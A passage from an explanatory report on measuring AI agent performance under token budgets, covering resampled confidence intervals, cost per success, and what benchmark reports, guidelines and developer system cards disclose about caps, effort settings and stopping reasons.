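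Adding up all six tasks would give 3.8 million tokens per success for F and 6.7 million for G. That comparison favours F because it uses few tokens on tasks it cannot do. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* likewise warns against treating early failure as efficiency.

### An interval from tasks and runs

Thirty runs per model are not 30 independent pieces of evidence, because five runs on an easy task mostly tell the same story. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* estimates that the 712 runs in each of its test conditions carried about as much information as 38 to 45 independent tasks. An interval for the invented results should allow for this, and resampling does so in four steps:

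1. Draw six tasks at random from the six, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw five of F's runs and five of G's in the same way.
3. Calculate both success rates and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this perhaps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With so few data, we can also calculate the spread of the resampled results directly. At 10 million tokens, G's 23-point lead has a standard deviation of 10.8 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 2 to 44 points. At 1 million tokens, F's 13-point lead has an interval of −7 to 33 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

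The separate intervals, 20% to 80% for F and 48% to 99% for G, are much wider. Their overlap is consistent with the finding that G is ahead, because both models attempted the same tasks. A draw with many hard tasks lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out in the difference. Treating G's 30 runs as independent would have given 58% to 89%, which is too narrow for a claim about other tasks of this kind.

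*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, uses a simpler version that averages the repeats of each task and resamples only the tasks. Here that would give an interval of 12 to 34 points for G's lead. The two-stage version usually gives too wide an interval, because the task averages already include the random variation between runs. It is still the safer choice for this data set. The six differences between the models happen to vary less than they normally would with five runs per task, so resampling only the tasks understates the uncertainty.

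Cost per success is harder to estimate. G solved task 6 in one of five runs, and about a third of the resamples of those runs would contain no success. The interval therefore has no upper limit, and the report should include that fact instead of presenting 49 million as a precise figure.

An alternative is to fit a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability. NIST, the US standards agency, tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it quantified uncertainty more efficiently than methods without such a model. The approach depends on choosing a suitable form for the statistical model, and six tasks are too few to check that choice.

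Six tasks are also too few for most other purposes. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* marks any group of fewer than six tasks as unstable, which would include both difficulty bands here. Even large suites can leave close comparisons unresolved. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results and found that 29.7% of comparisons on SWE-bench Lite were still unresolved when three quarters of its tasks were used.

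A short report on F and G could state that, with a cap of 10 million tokens, G succeeded in 73% of runs and F in 50%, a difference of 23 points (95% interval 2 to 44). It would also state that G was still improving on long tasks, that F gave up in every failed run, and that F used fewer tokens per success on short tasks. The curves and run log would follow.

### What a reader needs to redo the analysis

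The log is useful only with a description of the conditions. For F and G, a reader would need the following:

| Information | What it allows a reader to work out |
|---|---|
| Unit of the budget, with each type of token counted separately | The bill at other prices |
| Cap for each model and task | Whether the models had equal budgets |
| Reason each run stopped | Whether a higher cap could have helped |
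| Amount spent at the first success and in total | The success curves and the cost per success |
| Scaffold, model version and effort setting | Which system produced the results |
| Feedback given, and which submission counts | Whether a user without the test could expect the same |
| Whether the agent knew its limit | Whether long runs can stand in for short ones |

On the first item, *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) sets a good example. It calculates the bill from published prices, with and without the caching discount. It also records fresh input, cached input and output tokens for every run, so readers can recalculate the bill when prices change.

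Reports should describe caps in more detail than they usually do. *ClawsBench* allowed one small model 300 to 600 seconds per task and larger models 900, because the larger models respond more slowly. This may be reasonable, but it means the models were not tested under the same limit. In *GateTruth* (2026), which tests agents on chip design, the software checks the budget only between calls, so one long call can exceed it. Reports should therefore give the amount actually used beside the nominal cap.

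*GateTruth* also reports costs, which helps identify agents that barely tried. Llama 4 Maverick's costs were close to zero and it met none of eight objectives, which suggests that it gave up early. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control a robot, offers a usable rule for reporting why runs stopped. It counts a failed run as out of budget if time ran out or the agent stopped after using at least 95% of its simulated time. Only 8.6% of failed runs were out of budget by this rule, so a larger budget would probably not have made most of the others succeed.

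### What guidelines and developers disclose

AISI has called on evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It notes that some organisations now do so, but not consistently.

The official guidance covers part of the list. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, is aimed at independent evaluators. It advises them to report the reasoning effort and the uncertainty of the results, to document the provider, the sampling settings and whether safeguards were on, and to record the exact versions of the model and code. It also advises running several trials per item and keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions.

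Such logs would normally contain the number of tokens used and the reason for stopping, but NAAIMES asks evaluators only to keep the logs, not to publish them. It does not specifically ask for a token cap, the resources used up to the first success or whether the model knew its limit, partly because evaluations of agents are outside its scope. For those, it refers readers to other sources, including a NIST draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, says that the draft covers agents and has a section on analysing and reporting results.

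Developers' reports tend to identify results by effort setting, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 does. A correction two days after publication shows why the label matters. Anthropic had written that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at maximum effort, but it did best at high effort.

According to Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed the card, the coding scores are averages of five trials at maximum effort unless stated otherwise, and Anthropic took competitors' scores from their own reports instead of rerunning their models. These details help a reader configure the model, but an effort setting is not a budget cap, and an average of five trials doesn't show when each run succeeded. The competitors' scores may also come from different scaffolds and budgets.

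The card does disclose that in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a safety refusal caused the system to switch to Opus 4.8 partway through, which the score alone would not show. To calculate the cost per success, a reader would need to know how many tokens each model used in those trials.
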